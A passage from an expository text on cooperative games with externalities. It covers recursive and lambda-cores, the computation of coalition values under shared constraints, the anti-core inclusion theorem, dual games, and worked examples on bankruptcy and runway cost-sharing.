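Huang and Sjöström (2002), in *R-core Implementation*, acknowledge that their core is harder to obtain than the alpha-core or the beta-core. If any of the smaller games has an empty core, there is no prediction for that game, and the values that depend on it do not exist. Kóczy (2007), in *A Recursive Core for Partition Function Form Games*, solves this problem by treating every outcome of such a game as possible. He defines an optimistic core, where S leaves if at least one of the possible responses would make its members better off, and a pessimistic core, where S leaves only if all of them would. S leaves more readily under the optimistic definition, so the optimistic core is contained in the pessimistic one.

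The market with six firms instead of three shows how the versions work. If the firms form m groups, each group earns 144/(m + 1)²:

| Number of groups | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of each group | 36 | 16 | 9 | 5.76 | 4 | 2.94 |

Suppose firm 1 leaves a cartel of all six. The other five have two kinds of stable grouping. They can stay together and get 3.2 each if they share equally, or they can split into a group of three, with 3 each, and a group of two, with 4.5 each. In either case, if another firm left, the remaining four would do best to separate, and the firm that left would get only 2.94.

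Firm 1 therefore gets 16 or 9. In any division of the cartel's 36, at least one of the six firms gets 6 or less. That firm gains by leaving whether it is an optimist or a pessimist, so the recursive method predicts that the cartel will break up. The gamma value of a single firm is only 2.94, which would make the same cartel stable. With three firms the two methods gave the same prediction, so a result from a small example may not hold for a larger one.

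*Stationary consistent equilibrium coalition structures constitute the recursive core* (Kóczy, 2015) describes a bargaining game in which coalitions form one after another and shows that its equilibrium outcomes are those in the recursive core.

#### Averaging over the groupings

A modeller who cannot predict how outsiders will group themselves can average a coalition's values over the possible groupings. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2017), in *Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities*, describe a method that replaces each coalition's several values with a weighted average and then computes the Shapley value. When a single player faces two outsiders, their preferred weights are equal for the outsiders being together and being separate. Navarro, Rémila and Solal (2025), in *Cooperative Games with Externalities, Marginalism and the Average approach*,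 study a wider family of weights.

In Maskin's example, a single player's average value is 4.5, halfway between 0 and 9. The Shapley value gives 7.5 to a, 8 to b and 8.5 to c whether it uses these averages, the gamma values or the delta values, because switching between them changes all three single players' values by the same amount. So a group using the Shapley value in this example does not need to settle how the outsiders would behave, but a group using the core does.

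An average is a poor basis for a claim, however, because a firm that leaves may never receive it. In the three-firm market, a single firm's average value is 12.5, so the three claims add up to 37.5 and the core is empty. But a firm that left would receive either 9 or 16, and 16 only if the other two acted against their own interests.

### When every first mover's claim can be met

*A Sequential Approach to the Characteristic Function and the Core* (Currarini and Marini, 2001) bases its case for letting S lead on what the outsiders know. In a Nash equilibrium, each player needs to know who the other players are and what they want. Outsiders know this after a public departure, but not after a group of firms secretly breaks a cartel.

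Leading never gives S less than its gamma value when the outsiders have a single reply, so the lambda-core is harder to fill. Currarini and Marini prove that it is non-empty, and contains the equal split, under these conditions:

- Actions are strategic complements, meaning that when one player raises its action, the others gain more from raising theirs.
- The players are identical.
- Externalities all have the same sign, so raising an action either helps every other player or harms every other player.
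- Each player's payoff is strictly concave in its own action, and the equilibrium is unique.

Price competition is the standard example. Suppose three firms make similar products at no cost, and firm 1 sells 12 − 3p₁ + p₂ + p₃ units, where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the firms' prices. The other firms' sales follow the same pattern. If all three cooperate, they charge 6 and earn 36 each. If firms 1 and 2 act as a pair and set their prices first, they charge 4.2 and firm 3 responds by charging 3.4. Firms 1 and 2 then earn 29.4 each, and firm 3 earns about 34.7.

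The outsider does better than the leaders because the members of S charge at least as much as the outsiders. To prove this, suppose a member of S charged less than an outsider. The outsider has chosen the best price for itself, so, by symmetry and complementarity, the member could raise its own profit by charging more. Its higher price would also help the rest of S, both directly and by leading the outsiders to raise their prices. S would therefore not have chosen the lower price.

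An outsider could copy a member's price, but the price it chooses is at least as profitable, and it also benefits from the members' higher prices. Each outsider therefore earns at least as much as each member of S. If S could earn more per member than the equal split, the outsiders would too, and the total would exceed what all the players can earn together. So no coalition can do better than the equal split. Since gamma values are no higher than lambda values, the equal split is also in the gamma-core.

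The theorem does not cover competition in output, because a firm sells less when its rivals sell more. The equal split survived in the first market because the leaders' claims added up to exactly 36. Currarini and Marini warn that costs that are not proportional to output can make the lambda-core empty.

Chakrabarti and colleagues give a two-player example with an empty core. Player 1 chooses a₁ between 0 and 1 and earns (1 − a₁ − 2a₂)a₁, and player 2 chooses a₂ and earns (1 − 2a₁ − a₂)a₂. If player 1 leads and commits to 1/2, player 2's best response is 0, so player 1 drives player 2 out of the market and earns 1/4. Player 2 can do the same if it leads. A core allocation would therefore have to give the players at least 1/2 in total, but the most they can earn together is 1/4.

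### The same market with a cap on total output

A shared limit on output lets a leader drive its rivals out directly. Suppose a regulator caps total output in the three-firm market at 6 units, and a firm can sell nothing once the others have used up the cap. The cartel's joint profit is still 36, because it would sell 6 units anyway. But each firm's output now limits how much the others can sell (a feasibility externality) as well as affecting their profits directly, and this substantially changes the values of the smaller coalitions.

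A firm that moves first can sell all 6 units and earn 36, while a firm that moves last gets 0 because the other two have already used the whole cap. A pair can also earn 36 by moving first and gets 0 if it moves last.

Letting everyone choose at once does not determine a single value between these limits. If a firm's rivals sell Y units, it can sell at most 6 − Y. Without the cap it would want to sell (12 − Y)/2, which is never less than 6 − Y, so it sells all the capacity the others have left. Any split of the 6 units is therefore an equilibrium, including (2, 2, 2), (6, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 5). The price is 6 in all of them, so firm 1 can earn anything from 0 to 36, depending on its output. If the outsiders merge, S and the merged outsiders can also split the 6 units in any way, so the gamma and delta values are both undetermined.

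When there are several equilibria, the choice among them brings back the two limits. Chander's definition of gamma uses the equilibrium that is best for S, which would give every firm a minimum claim of 36. The claims would add up to 108, but there is only 36 to divide, so the core would be empty. Using the worst equilibrium would give every firm a minimum claim of 0, and the core would contain every division of the 36 that gives nobody a negative amount.

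The ranking of alpha, beta, gamma and lambda also fails here because alpha exceeds beta, as it did for the plant with limited capacity. A single firm's alpha is 36 and its beta is 0. Currarini and Marini's theorem does not apply either, because it too assumes that each player has a fixed set of actions.

A cap can change the values even if firms that choose at the same time would never reach it. Suppose the cap is 10. Three competing firms sell 9 units in total, so the gamma value of a single firm is still 9. Without a cap, a leader sells 6 units, its followers sell 2 each, and it earns 12. With the cap, the leader can sell 10 units at a price of 2, using up the whole cap and earning 20. The three firms' lambda claims then rise from 36 to 60 in total, so the lambda-core becomes empty while the gamma-core stays the same.

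The regulator could remove the problem by giving each firm its own quota, but the quotas would then determine how the 36 is divided. With quotas of 2 units each, every firm sells its full quota whatever the order of moves. A single firm is worth 12 and a pair 24, so the only division in the core is (12, 12, 12). With quotas of 4, 1 and 1, the only division in the core is (24, 6, 6).

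## Computing the values

Each definition of a coalition's value leads to a different kind of optimisation problem. Standard solvers can handle some of these in a fraction of a second, but others have no known fast method. The modeller has to solve a problem for every coalition, so the choice of definition limits how many players the model can include.

### One problem per coalition

| Value of S | What to solve |
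|---|---|
| First-mover value (equal to alpha if there are no direct externalities) | One optimisation: S's best plan while the outsiders are inactive |
| Last-mover value, if the outsiders have one best plan | Two optimisations in sequence: the outsiders' best plan, then S's best reply |
| Last-mover value, if the outsiders have several best plans | A two-level problem: S's best reply to whichever of those plans suits it most (maximum version) or least (minimum version) |
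| Beta | A minimum of maxima: the outsiders' plan that makes S's best reply worth the least |
| Gamma or delta | An equilibrium problem: plans that are all best replies to one another |
| Lambda | An optimisation over S's plans, with an equilibrium problem to solve for each plan |

With n players there are 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, so ten players require 1,023 optimisations for the first-mover values. These optimisations also give the outsiders' best plans, since N\S is a coalition too. If those plans are stored and there are no ties, the last-mover values need only 1,022 more optimisations. Twenty players form 1,048,575 coalitions, and computing their first-mover values takes about three hours if each optimisation takes a hundredth of a second.

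Split orders take far longer to compute because a coalition of s players can be split into early and late movers in 2ˢ ways. The total over all nonempty coalitions of n players is 3ⁿ − 1. For twenty players this is about 3.5 billion splits, which would take more than a year to compute at the same speed. Each split is also a harder problem, because the early movers have to anticipate the outsiders' reply.

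In their preprint, Atay and Trudeau count n! combinations of strategies for a last-mover value and 2^|S| × n! for all the splits of S. If S has five of the ten jobs in a queue, that is about 3.6 million and 116 million combinations, respectively. But a modeller who solves the two steps in sequence does not need to try every combination. The five outsiders can choose their slots in 30,240 ways, and S can then fill the remaining slots in 120 ways, so 30,360 checks are enough if the outsiders have only one best plan.

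A modeller who needs only the Shapley value can estimate it from a random sample of arrival orders. With twenty players, a sample of 1,000 orders requires computing the values of at most 19,001 coalitions.

### Linear profits and shared resources

Suppose S chooses quantities x to maximise its profit c·x, subject to

Ax ≤ b − By, x ≥ 0.

Here b lists the stocks of the resources (it is no longer a plan, as in earlier sections), y is the outsiders' use, and A and B convert activities into amounts of each resource. For a given y this is a linear programme, so it has a dual problem with the same optimal value. In the dual, we choose a price for each resource to make the remaining stock worth as little as possible. The prices π must be high enough that the resources for any activity cost at least what the activity earns:

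minimise π·(b − By), subject to Aᵀπ ≥ c, π ≥ 0.

Hostile outsiders choose y to minimise S's profit, and the dual chooses π to minimise the same amount. We can therefore merge the two steps into one minimisation:

v_β(S) = minimum over y and π of π·b − π·By.

The last term multiplies two unknowns, so the problem is bilinear. It is linear in y for fixed prices and linear in the prices for fixed y, but it is not convex in both together.

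For example, suppose a machine has 10 hours available, S earns 3 per hour, and the outsiders can take up to 4 hours. If S moves first, it earns 30. If hostile outsiders move first, the problem is to minimise π(10 − y), where y is the number of hours they take, between 0 and 4, and π is the dual price of an hour, which must be at least 3. The solution is π = 3 and y = 4, so S earns 18.

The value of S is always easy to compute when there is one shared resource, because the outsiders affect S's profit only through how much they leave, and taking more never raises it. The modeller finds the most they can take and solves S's problem once. The same method works for several resources if the outsiders have a single plan that takes the maximum amount of every resource at once.

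The problem becomes hard when the outsiders have to choose which resources to take. Suppose each hour of S's production also needs an hour of labour, 10 hours of labour are available, and the outsiders can take 4 hours in total. If they take 4 machine hours or 4 labour hours, S earns 18. If they take 2 of each, S earns 24. Whenever f_N is convex and revenues are concave, S's profit is concave in the outsiders' plan, which means that averaging two plans leaves S with at least the average of the two profits. S's profit is then lowest at a corner of the outsiders' feasible set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of resources.

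A delivery example shows how hard the choice can be. Suppose S has several orders worth 1 each. Each order needs a chilled and a dry ingredient of equal weight, which no other order uses, and S can fill part of an order with part of its ingredients. The outsiders have one van for chilled goods and one for dry goods, and each van can carry half the total weight of the chilled ingredients. To reduce S to 0, they have to take all of one ingredient for every order, which they can do exactly when the orders divide into two groups of equal weight. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided this way is a classic NP-hard problem, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, so computing beta in the linear case is NP-hard too.

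If the ingredients weigh 5, 4 and 3, no equal division exists and each van can carry 6. The outsiders do the most harm by loading the 5 into one van and the 3, along with three quarters of the 4, into the other. S can then fill a quarter of one order, so beta is 0.25.

### Algorithms for shared constraints

Computer scientists study the same structure as a min-max problem with coupled constraints, in which a leader minimises a payoff, a follower maximises it, and the leader's choice limits the follower's options. For the beta value, the outsiders lead and S follows.

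*Minimax Problems with Coupled Linear Constraints* (Tsaknakis, Hong and Zhang, 2021) proves that these problems are NP-hard even if the payoff is strongly convex in the leader's action and strongly concave in the follower's. Without the shared constraint, such problems have fast solution methods. In one of the paper's examples, the payoff is x² − xy/2 − 4y² and the follower must choose y = x/2. Substituting gives −x²/4, so the leader has to minimise a concave function although the payoff is convex in x. *Calm local optimality for couple-constrained minimax problems* (2025) notes that a linear inequality is enough to make the problem NP-hard. These results are consistent with the easy case of one shared resource, where the outsiders affect S only through what they leave, because in the hard cases the leader's action also affects the payoff directly.

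Tsaknakis and colleagues also extend the dual method to nonlinear payoffs. They assign a Lagrange multiplier to each shared constraint and let the leader choose the multipliers along with its own action, so neither side's choice limits the other's. The new problem has the same value and solutions as the original if the payoff is strongly concave in the follower's action and, whatever the leader does, the follower can meet the constraints from the interior of its own action set. However, the new problem still contains products of the multipliers and the leader's actions.

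Several algorithms find solutions under further conditions. Goktas and Greenwald published two in 2021. Their *Gradient Descent Ascent in Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2022) describes faster ones that adjust both sides' actions at every step. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Loop Penalty-based Algorithm for Stochastic Minimax Optimization with Nonlinear Coupled Constraints*, replace the shared constraints with a penalty that grows as the algorithm runs. *A single loop method for quadratic minmax optimization* (2026) covers quadratic payoffs.

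| Method | Main conditions | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Goktas and Greenwald, 2021 | The follower's best payoff is convex in the leader's action; the follower can always meet the constraints with room to spare | The solution, in about 1/ε³ steps for an error of ε |
| Goktas and Greenwald, 2022 | Payoff and constraints are convex in the leader's action and concave in the follower's; the same room to spare; known prices | The solution, on average, in about 1/ε² steps |
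| Cao and colleagues | The follower maximises a concave payoff over a convex set that is never empty | A stationary point, where small changes appear to bring no gain |
| *A single loop method for quadratic minmax optimization* | Quadratic payoff; with shared constraints, a start near a stationary point | A stationary point |

The 2021 conditions rarely hold for beta. If f_N is convex and revenues are concave, S's best payoff is concave in the outsiders' plan, so it can also be convex only if it is linear, like 30 − 3y in the machine example. The room-to-spare condition also fails whenever the outsiders can use up a resource, as the growers can with their tank.

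The 2022 methods avoid the first difficulty by assuming the modeller already knows the right prices. In the linear case, knowing them would reduce the bilinear problem to a linear programme in y. Goktas and Greenwald give a formula for the prices in one class of problems, which includes markets where buyers spend fixed budgets.

The conditions of Cao and colleagues fit beta much better because they do not require S's best payoff to be convex in the outsiders' plan. But a stationary point need not be the worst case for S. In one of their examples, three earlier methods sometimes stop at a point where the payoff is 0, although the true minimum is about −0.76. Their method reached the minimum from every starting point they tried, but their theory does not guarantee this in general.

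Even stationary points can be hard to find if payoffs are neither convex nor concave. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) explains that a constraint keeping the two sides' choices nearly equal turns the search into a variational inequality, a type of problem also used to describe equilibria. Many variational inequalities are PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game.

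### Ties, and two senses of "optimistic"

When the outsiders have several best plans, the modeller first computes their best total, r. The maximum last-mover value then takes one more optimisation, which maximises S's revenue over the combinations in f_N where the outsiders earn r with a plan they could carry out while S is inactive. For the minimum last-mover value, the modeller has to find which of the outsiders' best plans leaves S with the least revenue. This is a minimum of maxima, like beta.

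Researchers in two-level programming call these two ways of breaking ties "optimistic" and "pessimistic". The lower-level player breaks ties in favour of the upper-level player in the optimistic version and against it in the pessimistic version. Goktas and Greenwald mention the names "strong" and "weak" for the corresponding equilibria.

Atay and Trudeau use the same words for upper and lower limits on a coalition's value, which may come from different orders of moves. For buyer 1 in the example with rising costs, the meanings differ:

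| | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level programming (how the outsiders break ties when buyer 1 goes last) | 2 | 1 |
| Limits on buyer 1's value | 8 | 1 |

Software for two-level problems usually solves the optimistic version because it is easier. Under a negative externality, a modeller who doesn't check the setting gets a value of 2, which equals neither limit.

### Numerical errors and how to detect them

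**Local solutions.** A common method for bilinear problems alternates between solving for the prices with the outsiders' plan fixed and solving for the plan with the prices fixed. In the delivery example, if it starts with the 4 in one van and the 3 and 5 in the other, it ends with three fifths of the 5 loaded and gives S a value of 0.4. No small change to the loads would lower this value, but the true beta is 0.25. Errors of this kind always make S's guaranteed value too high. Different starting points may give different answers, and a beta above the minimum last-mover value is certainly wrong. An exact solver also reports a lower bound, which shows how far off the answer could be.

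Goktas and Greenwald apply a standard gradient method to the problem described earlier, in which the leader minimises x² + y + 1 and the follower can choose y only up to −x. The method ignores the effect of x on y's limit, so its steps average out at x = 0, where the payoff is 1. The correct payoff is 3/4, at x = 1/2. The modeller can detect the error by moving x slightly and solving the follower's problem again, since the payoff falls to 0.91 at x = 0.1.

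When several choices are optimal, a solver may return any one of them. In the example with rising costs, it may return either four or five units for buyers 2 and 3, so buyer 1's value comes out as 2 or 1. If the value changes when the modeller reorders the players or switches solvers, there is probably a tie.

Near-ties cause the same problem if the solver stops early. If buyer 3's third unit is worth 4.01, buyers 2 and 3 gain only 0.01 by buying five units instead of four. A solver that accepts any plan within 0.1% of the best total of about 32 may return four units, which raises buyer 1's value from 1 to 2.

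Equilibrium solvers can also miss solutions. In the three-firm market with a cap of 6 units, a solver that treats the market as a single variational inequality returns only the equal split, although every other split is an equilibrium.

**Limits on prices.** Exact methods for bilinear problems often need an upper limit on each price. If the limit is too low, the computed value of S is too high. With four orders of equal weight in the delivery example, beta is 0, but limiting prices to 0.9 gives 0.4. If a price equals its limit in the solution, the limit may be too low.

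**Indivisible jobs.** The dual gives the exact value only if S can carry out fractions of an activity. If each of S's jobs takes 4 hours on the machine and earns 12, the 6 hours left by the outsiders are enough for only one job, so S earns 12, but the dual gives 18. The modeller can easily spot the error by checking S's plan as well as its value, because the plan contains one and a half jobs.

Another check works for any model that satisfies feasibility complementarity. If S goes first and the outsiders go last, the combined plan is feasible for everyone, so their two values cannot add up to more than v(N). For buyer 1 and the other two buyers, the sum is 8 + 24 = 32, below v(N) = 34. A sum above v(N) means there is a mistake in one of the three optimisations or in the feasible sets.

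## Using the values as lower and upper limits when dividing the gains

A coalition's first-mover value and its outsiders' last-mover value sum to at most v(N). The previous section used this fact to detect errors in computed values. It also shows how a group can use the two values together when dividing its total.

### Floors and ceilings

A pessimistic value is the least that coalition S can expect if it breaks away, so it is a lower limit on what a division should give S. The core contains the divisions that give every coalition at least its pessimistic value.

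An optimistic value is the most that S can expect, and it depends on the outsiders giving way. S therefore has no claim to that much, but the value serves as an upper limit on what a division should give it. The divisions of v(N) that give every coalition at most its optimistic value form the anti-core. In their preprint, Atay and Trudeau justify upper limits partly by fairness and partly by stability, since other players may withdraw if a coalition gets more than its best case.

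In the tank example, the first-mover values are 8, 6 and 4 for single growers and 14, 12 and 10 for pairs. Because the total is 15, a ceiling of 14 for growers 1 and 2 means that grower 3 must get at least 1. Similarly, the last-mover value of 9 for growers 1 and 2 means that grower 3 can get at most 6. The two tests therefore allow these payments, provided they add up to 15:

| | Last-mover values as floors (core) | First-mover values as ceilings (anti-core) |
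|---|---|---|
| Grower 1 | 0 to 8 | 5 to 8 |
| Grower 2 | 0 to 7 | 3 to 6 |
| Grower 3 | 0 to 6 | 1 to 4 |

Testing the core on optimistic values is a common error, because it requires every coalition to receive what it would earn by going first, although a coalition and its outsiders cannot both go first. Under a negative externality, the test fails unless no coalition can earn more by going first than its members earn together under the plan that maximizes total revenue. Let a* be that plan. A player who goes first can earn at least its own revenue at a*, so the core would have to pay each player at least that much. These revenues already add up to v(N), so each player would get exactly its own revenue, and no coalition could have a first-mover value above its members' combined revenue at a*. An empty core therefore shows only that some coalition would gain by going first, and is not evidence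 that the group will break up.

*On the effects of a common-pool resource on cooperation among firms* (2016) compares optimistic and pessimistic games for firms that draw on a shared stock. If the optimistic game has a non-empty core, so does the pessimistic game, because its lower limits on coalitions' payoffs are no higher.

### Why respecting the ceilings also meets the floors

Atay and Trudeau prove that the anti-core of the optimistic game is always contained in the core of the pessimistic game. When S moves first and the outsiders reply, feasibility complementarity means that everyone together could have carried out the combined plan, so

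v_F(S) + v_L(N\S) ≤ v(N).

This holds whichever of its best plans S chooses, so v_L can be either the minimum or the maximum last-mover value.

Now take any division x that respects the first-mover ceilings, and write x(S) for the total it pays S. The outsiders get the rest, so

x(N\S) = v(N) − x(S) ≥ v(N) − v_F(S) ≥ v_L(N\S).

Every coalition smaller than N is the set of outsiders for some S, so every coalition gets at least its last-mover value. If the upper limits are maximum last-mover values instead, the same steps show that every coalition gets at least its first-mover value. The first result is the useful one under a negative externality and the second under a positive one, but neither proof depends on the sign of the externality.

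For the three buyers with rising costs, the ceilings limit buyer 1 to between 2 and 8, buyer 2 to between 10 and 17, and buyer 3 to between 13 and 21. The floors, from the minimum last-mover values, allow 1 to 10, 9 to 17 and 11 to 22. A group that has found a division within the ceilings does not need to compute the floors, and so avoids about half the optimisations.

The preprint claims this inclusion under a positive externality only when a coalition does best by moving last. The inclusion also holds for the larger upper limits that come from split orders. Members of S who move early can only add to the outsiders' options, so the outsiders still earn at least v_F(N\S). Since everyone's plans are jointly feasible, S can get at most v(N) − v_F(N\S). The rest of the proof is unchanged.

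The proof needs feasibility complementarity. In the earlier example with two budgets of 10 euros, the two values add up to more than the grand coalition can spend, so a division within the upper limits may fall below a lower limit.

Atay and Trudeau note that the inclusion still holds with direct externalities if the two sides' plans are feasible together and the two sides account for all the damage between them. In the four-job queue, the inconsistent rules gave a sum of −14, above v(N) = −18.

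### Why a division within the ceilings exists under a negative externality

Under a negative externality, if each player is paid its own revenue at the joint optimum a*, with no transfers, no coalition receives more than its first-mover ceiling. When a coalition S goes first, the outsiders have not taken anything away from it, so it can carry out its part of a* or something better. Its first-mover value is therefore at least its members' combined revenue at a*, which is what this division pays them.

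The growers' joint plan gives two units to grower 1 and one each to the others, so they receive 8, 4 and 3. Grower 1 receives exactly its upper limit, and the other two receive less than theirs.

By the inclusion theorem, the division also meets every last-mover floor, so the core of the last-mover game is never empty under a negative externality. Unlike the existence theorems for alpha and lambda, this result requires neither convex strategy sets nor identical players, so it covers indivisible things such as slots in a queue.

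There may be several such divisions. At their joint optimum, the buyers with rising costs take five units, one for buyer 1 and two each for buyers 2 and 3. The optimum does not determine who pays for which unit. If buyer 1 pays the cost of 0, buyer 2 pays 1 and 2, and buyer 3 pays 3 and 4, they gain 6, 15 and 13. If buyer 1 pays 4, buyer 2 pays 2 and 3, and buyer 3 pays 0 and 1, they gain 2, 13 and 19. Both divisions respect every ceiling, but buyer 1 gains three times as much in the first.

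The preprint also proves existence by reversing the Bondareva–Shapley test. Players again divide their time among coalitions, and the anti-core is non-empty exactly when no such division yields less than v(N). If each grower spends half their time in each of their two pairs, the first-mover values yield (14 + 12 + 10)/2 = 18, which is more than v(N) = 15.

### Where the proof fails under a positive externality

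In the earlier example with falling costs, the three buyers can earn 15 together, but their last-mover values are 7 for buyer 1 and 0 each for buyers 2 and 3. If these values are upper limits, the group can distribute at most 7 of the 15, so the anti-core is empty.

The existence proof fails at the step where S carries out its part of the joint plan without the outsiders. Suppose in the joint plan buyer 2 pays for the last two of the seven units, at 1 each, and gains 16. These units cost 1 only because the others have paid for the expensive ones. If the others buy nothing, buyer 2 would have to pay 14 and 9 for two units. Buying last does not help buyer 2 either, because buyers 1 and 3 would buy nothing by themselves.

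The ceilings are therefore too low to use as a standard of fairness, because most of the gain arises only when all three buy, and no buyer's individual ceiling includes that part. The floors still work as lower limits. Only buyers 2 and 3 together have a first-mover value above 0, and it is 8, so the core contains every division in which nobody gets a negative amount and buyer 1 gets at most 7, including the one that pays each buyer 5.

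Under a positive externality, even the lower limits can be impossible to satisfy together. In a queue where players buy their own machines and can use each other's empty slots, the core of the pessimistic game is sometimes empty. The inclusion theorem implies that the anti-core of the optimistic game is then empty too. Atay and Trudeau acknowledge that it may seem counterintuitive for harmful effects to produce stable games and helpful ones to produce unstable games. They explain that players who benefit from others' actions are more tempted to free ride.

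### When both games give the same answer

Limiting what S receives is the same as guaranteeing something to its outsiders. A ceiling of v(S) for S is a floor of v(N) − v(S) for N\S. If we convert every ceiling in this way, we get a new game, the dual of v:

v*(S) = v(N) − v(N\S).

The anti-core of v is therefore the core of v*. If the optimistic and pessimistic games are duals, the upper and lower limits allow the same divisions, so the group needs only one of the games.

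Their Shapley values are also equal. Suppose player i arrives after the players in P. In the dual game, i adds v(N\P) − v(N\(P ∪ {i})), which is what i adds in the original game when everyone arrives in the reverse order. Every order has a reverse, so averaging over all orders gives the same result in both games.

Suppose S makes its best choice first and the outsiders then make theirs. The games are dual exactly when this reaches the joint optimum for every S, because v_F(S) + v_L(N\S) then equals v(N). If the first side has several best plans, all of them must lead to the joint optimum under a negative externality, because the pessimistic value breaks ties against the side that moves last, while under a positive externality one is enough.

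The tank example fails the test. If grower 1 goes first, it draws two units, growers 2 and 3 draw one each, and the total is 15. If grower 2 goes first, it also draws two units, the others make 8 from the remaining two, and the total is only 14.

#### Dividing an estate

Suppose an estate of 200 must be divided among three creditors who claim 100, 200 and 300. Barry O'Neill used cooperative games to study such problems in 1982. A coalition that goes first takes its combined claims or the whole estate, whichever is smaller. A coalition that goes last takes what remains, if anything, after the outsiders have collected their claims in full.

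| Coalition | First-mover value | Last-mover value |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 100 | 0 |
| {2} | 200 | 0 |
| {3} | 200 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 200 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 200 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | 200 | 100 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 200 | 200 |

According to *Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency* (2025), Driessen called the first of these the greedy game and O'Neill called the second the modest game. The two games are dual because the whole estate is paid out whoever goes first. For example, if creditor 1 goes first, they take 100 and leave 100 for the other two.

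The core of the greedy game would require payments of at least 100, 200 and 200 from an estate of 200, which is impossible. The correct tests are the core of the modest game and the anti-core of the greedy game. Both allow any division that pays each creditor between zero and its claim.

The Shapley value averages what each creditor collects over the six orders of arrival, which is the rule that O'Neill proposed:

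| Order of arrival | Creditor 1 | Creditor 2 | Creditor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Average | 33.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

The modest game gives the same result. Creditor 1 adds 100 when it arrives last and nothing otherwise, for an average of 200/6 = 33.3. Creditors 2 and 3 each add 200 when they arrive last and 100 when they join the other before creditor 1 arrives, for an average of 500/6 = 83.3.

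Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, used the modest game to explain a puzzling Talmudic ruling on these same claims, which divides an estate of 200 into 50, 75 and 75. They showed that this division is the game's nucleolus, which makes the smallest surplus of any coalition over its value as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Here the smallest surplus is 50, shared by creditor 1, who gets 50 against a value of 0, and creditors 2 and 3 together, who get 150 against a value of 100. Paying creditor 1 more or less than 50 would reduce one of these surpluses. Under the Shapley value, creditor 1's surplus is only 33.3.

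Both divisions are in the core, and so is proportional division, which pays 33.3, 66.7 and 100. The core therefore excludes very little in this problem, and the group has to choose a rule on other grounds. For an estate of 300, the Shapley value and the Talmud's ruling both give 50, 100 and 150. Yamazaki and Matsui (2025), in *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games*, prove that the Shapley value pays each creditor half its claim whenever the estate is half the total claims, as it is here. They also show that calculating the Shapley value exactly is NP-hard, so the sampling method described earlier is useful when there are many creditors.

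#### Sharing the cost of a runway

Stephen Littlechild and Guillermo Owen introduced the airport problem in 1973. Suppose airlines 1, 2 and 3 need runways that would cost 6, 9 and 15, and the longest one can serve all three. A coalition that goes first pays for the longest runway any of its members needs. A coalition that goes last pays only for any extension it needs. If airline 2 goes first, it pays 9 and the others pay 6 to extend the runway. If airline 3 goes first, it pays 15 and the others pay nothing. The total is 15 whichever coalition goes first, so the game in which coalitions go first and the game in which they go last are dual.

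The Shapley value charges the airlines 2, 3.5 and 9.5. All three share the cost of the first stretch (6) equally, airlines 2 and 3 split the next 3, and airline 3 pays the last 6 alone. The externality is positive here, so the existence theorem does not apply, but the anti-core is still non-empty. It contains the divisions in which every coalition pays at least the cost of the extension it would need if it went last.

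Atay and Trudeau also apply the test to streaming platforms, where Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero had already shown that the optimistic and pessimistic ways of dividing revenue are dual.

#### Fixed and variable demand

The two games are also dual in joint production if each buyer needs a fixed amount whatever it costs. Suppose the three buyers with rising costs need exactly two, two and three units. The seven units cost 0 + 1 + … + 6 = 21. If buyer 1 goes first, it pays 1 and the others pay 20. If it goes last, it pays 11 and the others pay 10. The order changes how much each buyer pays but not how much the plant produces, so the Shapley value charges the buyers 6, 6 and 9 in both games. The same reasoning applies if costs fall.

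When buyers can choose how much to buy, the order also affects production. If buyer 1 goes first, it buys a second unit for 1 because the unit is worth 3 to it. This pushes the others onto more expensive units and raises the group's total cost by 5, so the group earns 2 less than it could. The games are therefore not dual, and their Shapley values differ:

| Game | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Buyer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
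| First-mover values | 4.5 | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| Last-mover values (minimum) | 5.2 | 12.7 | 16.2 |

### When the Shapley value is stable

Shapley gave a condition in 1971 that guarantees that the Shapley value is in the core. A game is **convex** if a player never adds less by joining a larger group. For any groups S and T where S is contained in T and neither contains player i,

v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

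To see why this is enough, suppose the players arrive in some order and each receives what it adds. If the members of S had arrived in the same order without anyone else, together they would have added v(S). Outsiders who arrive among them never reduce what each member adds, so S gets at least v(S). Every order therefore gives a division in the core. The Shapley value is the average of these divisions, so it also gives every coalition at least its value.

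A game is **concave** if the inequality always goes the other way. The same argument then shows that no coalition gets more than its value, so the Shapley value is in the anti-core. If the optimistic game is concave, its Shapley value is also in the core of the pessimistic game, by the inclusion theorem.

This gives the modeller another way to find a division within the limits when the pessimistic game is not convex. In the tank example, the last-mover game is not convex, because grower 1 adds 9 by joining grower 2 but only 8 by joining growers 2 and 3. The first-mover game is concave. Grower 1 adds 8 when it arrives first or second and 5 when it arrives last, and the other two growers follow the same pattern. The first-mover Shapley value, 7, 5 and 3, therefore respects every upper and lower limit.

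Convexity is sufficient but not necessary. The last-mover Shapley value (5.5, 5 and 4.5) also meets every lower limit, but it exceeds an upper limit because grower 3 receives 4.5, more than the 4 it could earn by going first, when the tank is full.

For the buyers with falling costs, the pessimistic game is convex, and its Shapley value of 2.3, 6.3 and 6.3 is in the core. So a group can have a stable Shapley value even when no division stays within the upper limits.

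### Averaging the two values

A group that does not want to choose between the two games could average them, as Banerjee proposed in 2024. Atay and Trudeau justify averaging with the negotiation described earlier, in which S arrives last and pays the outsiders to undo their choice.

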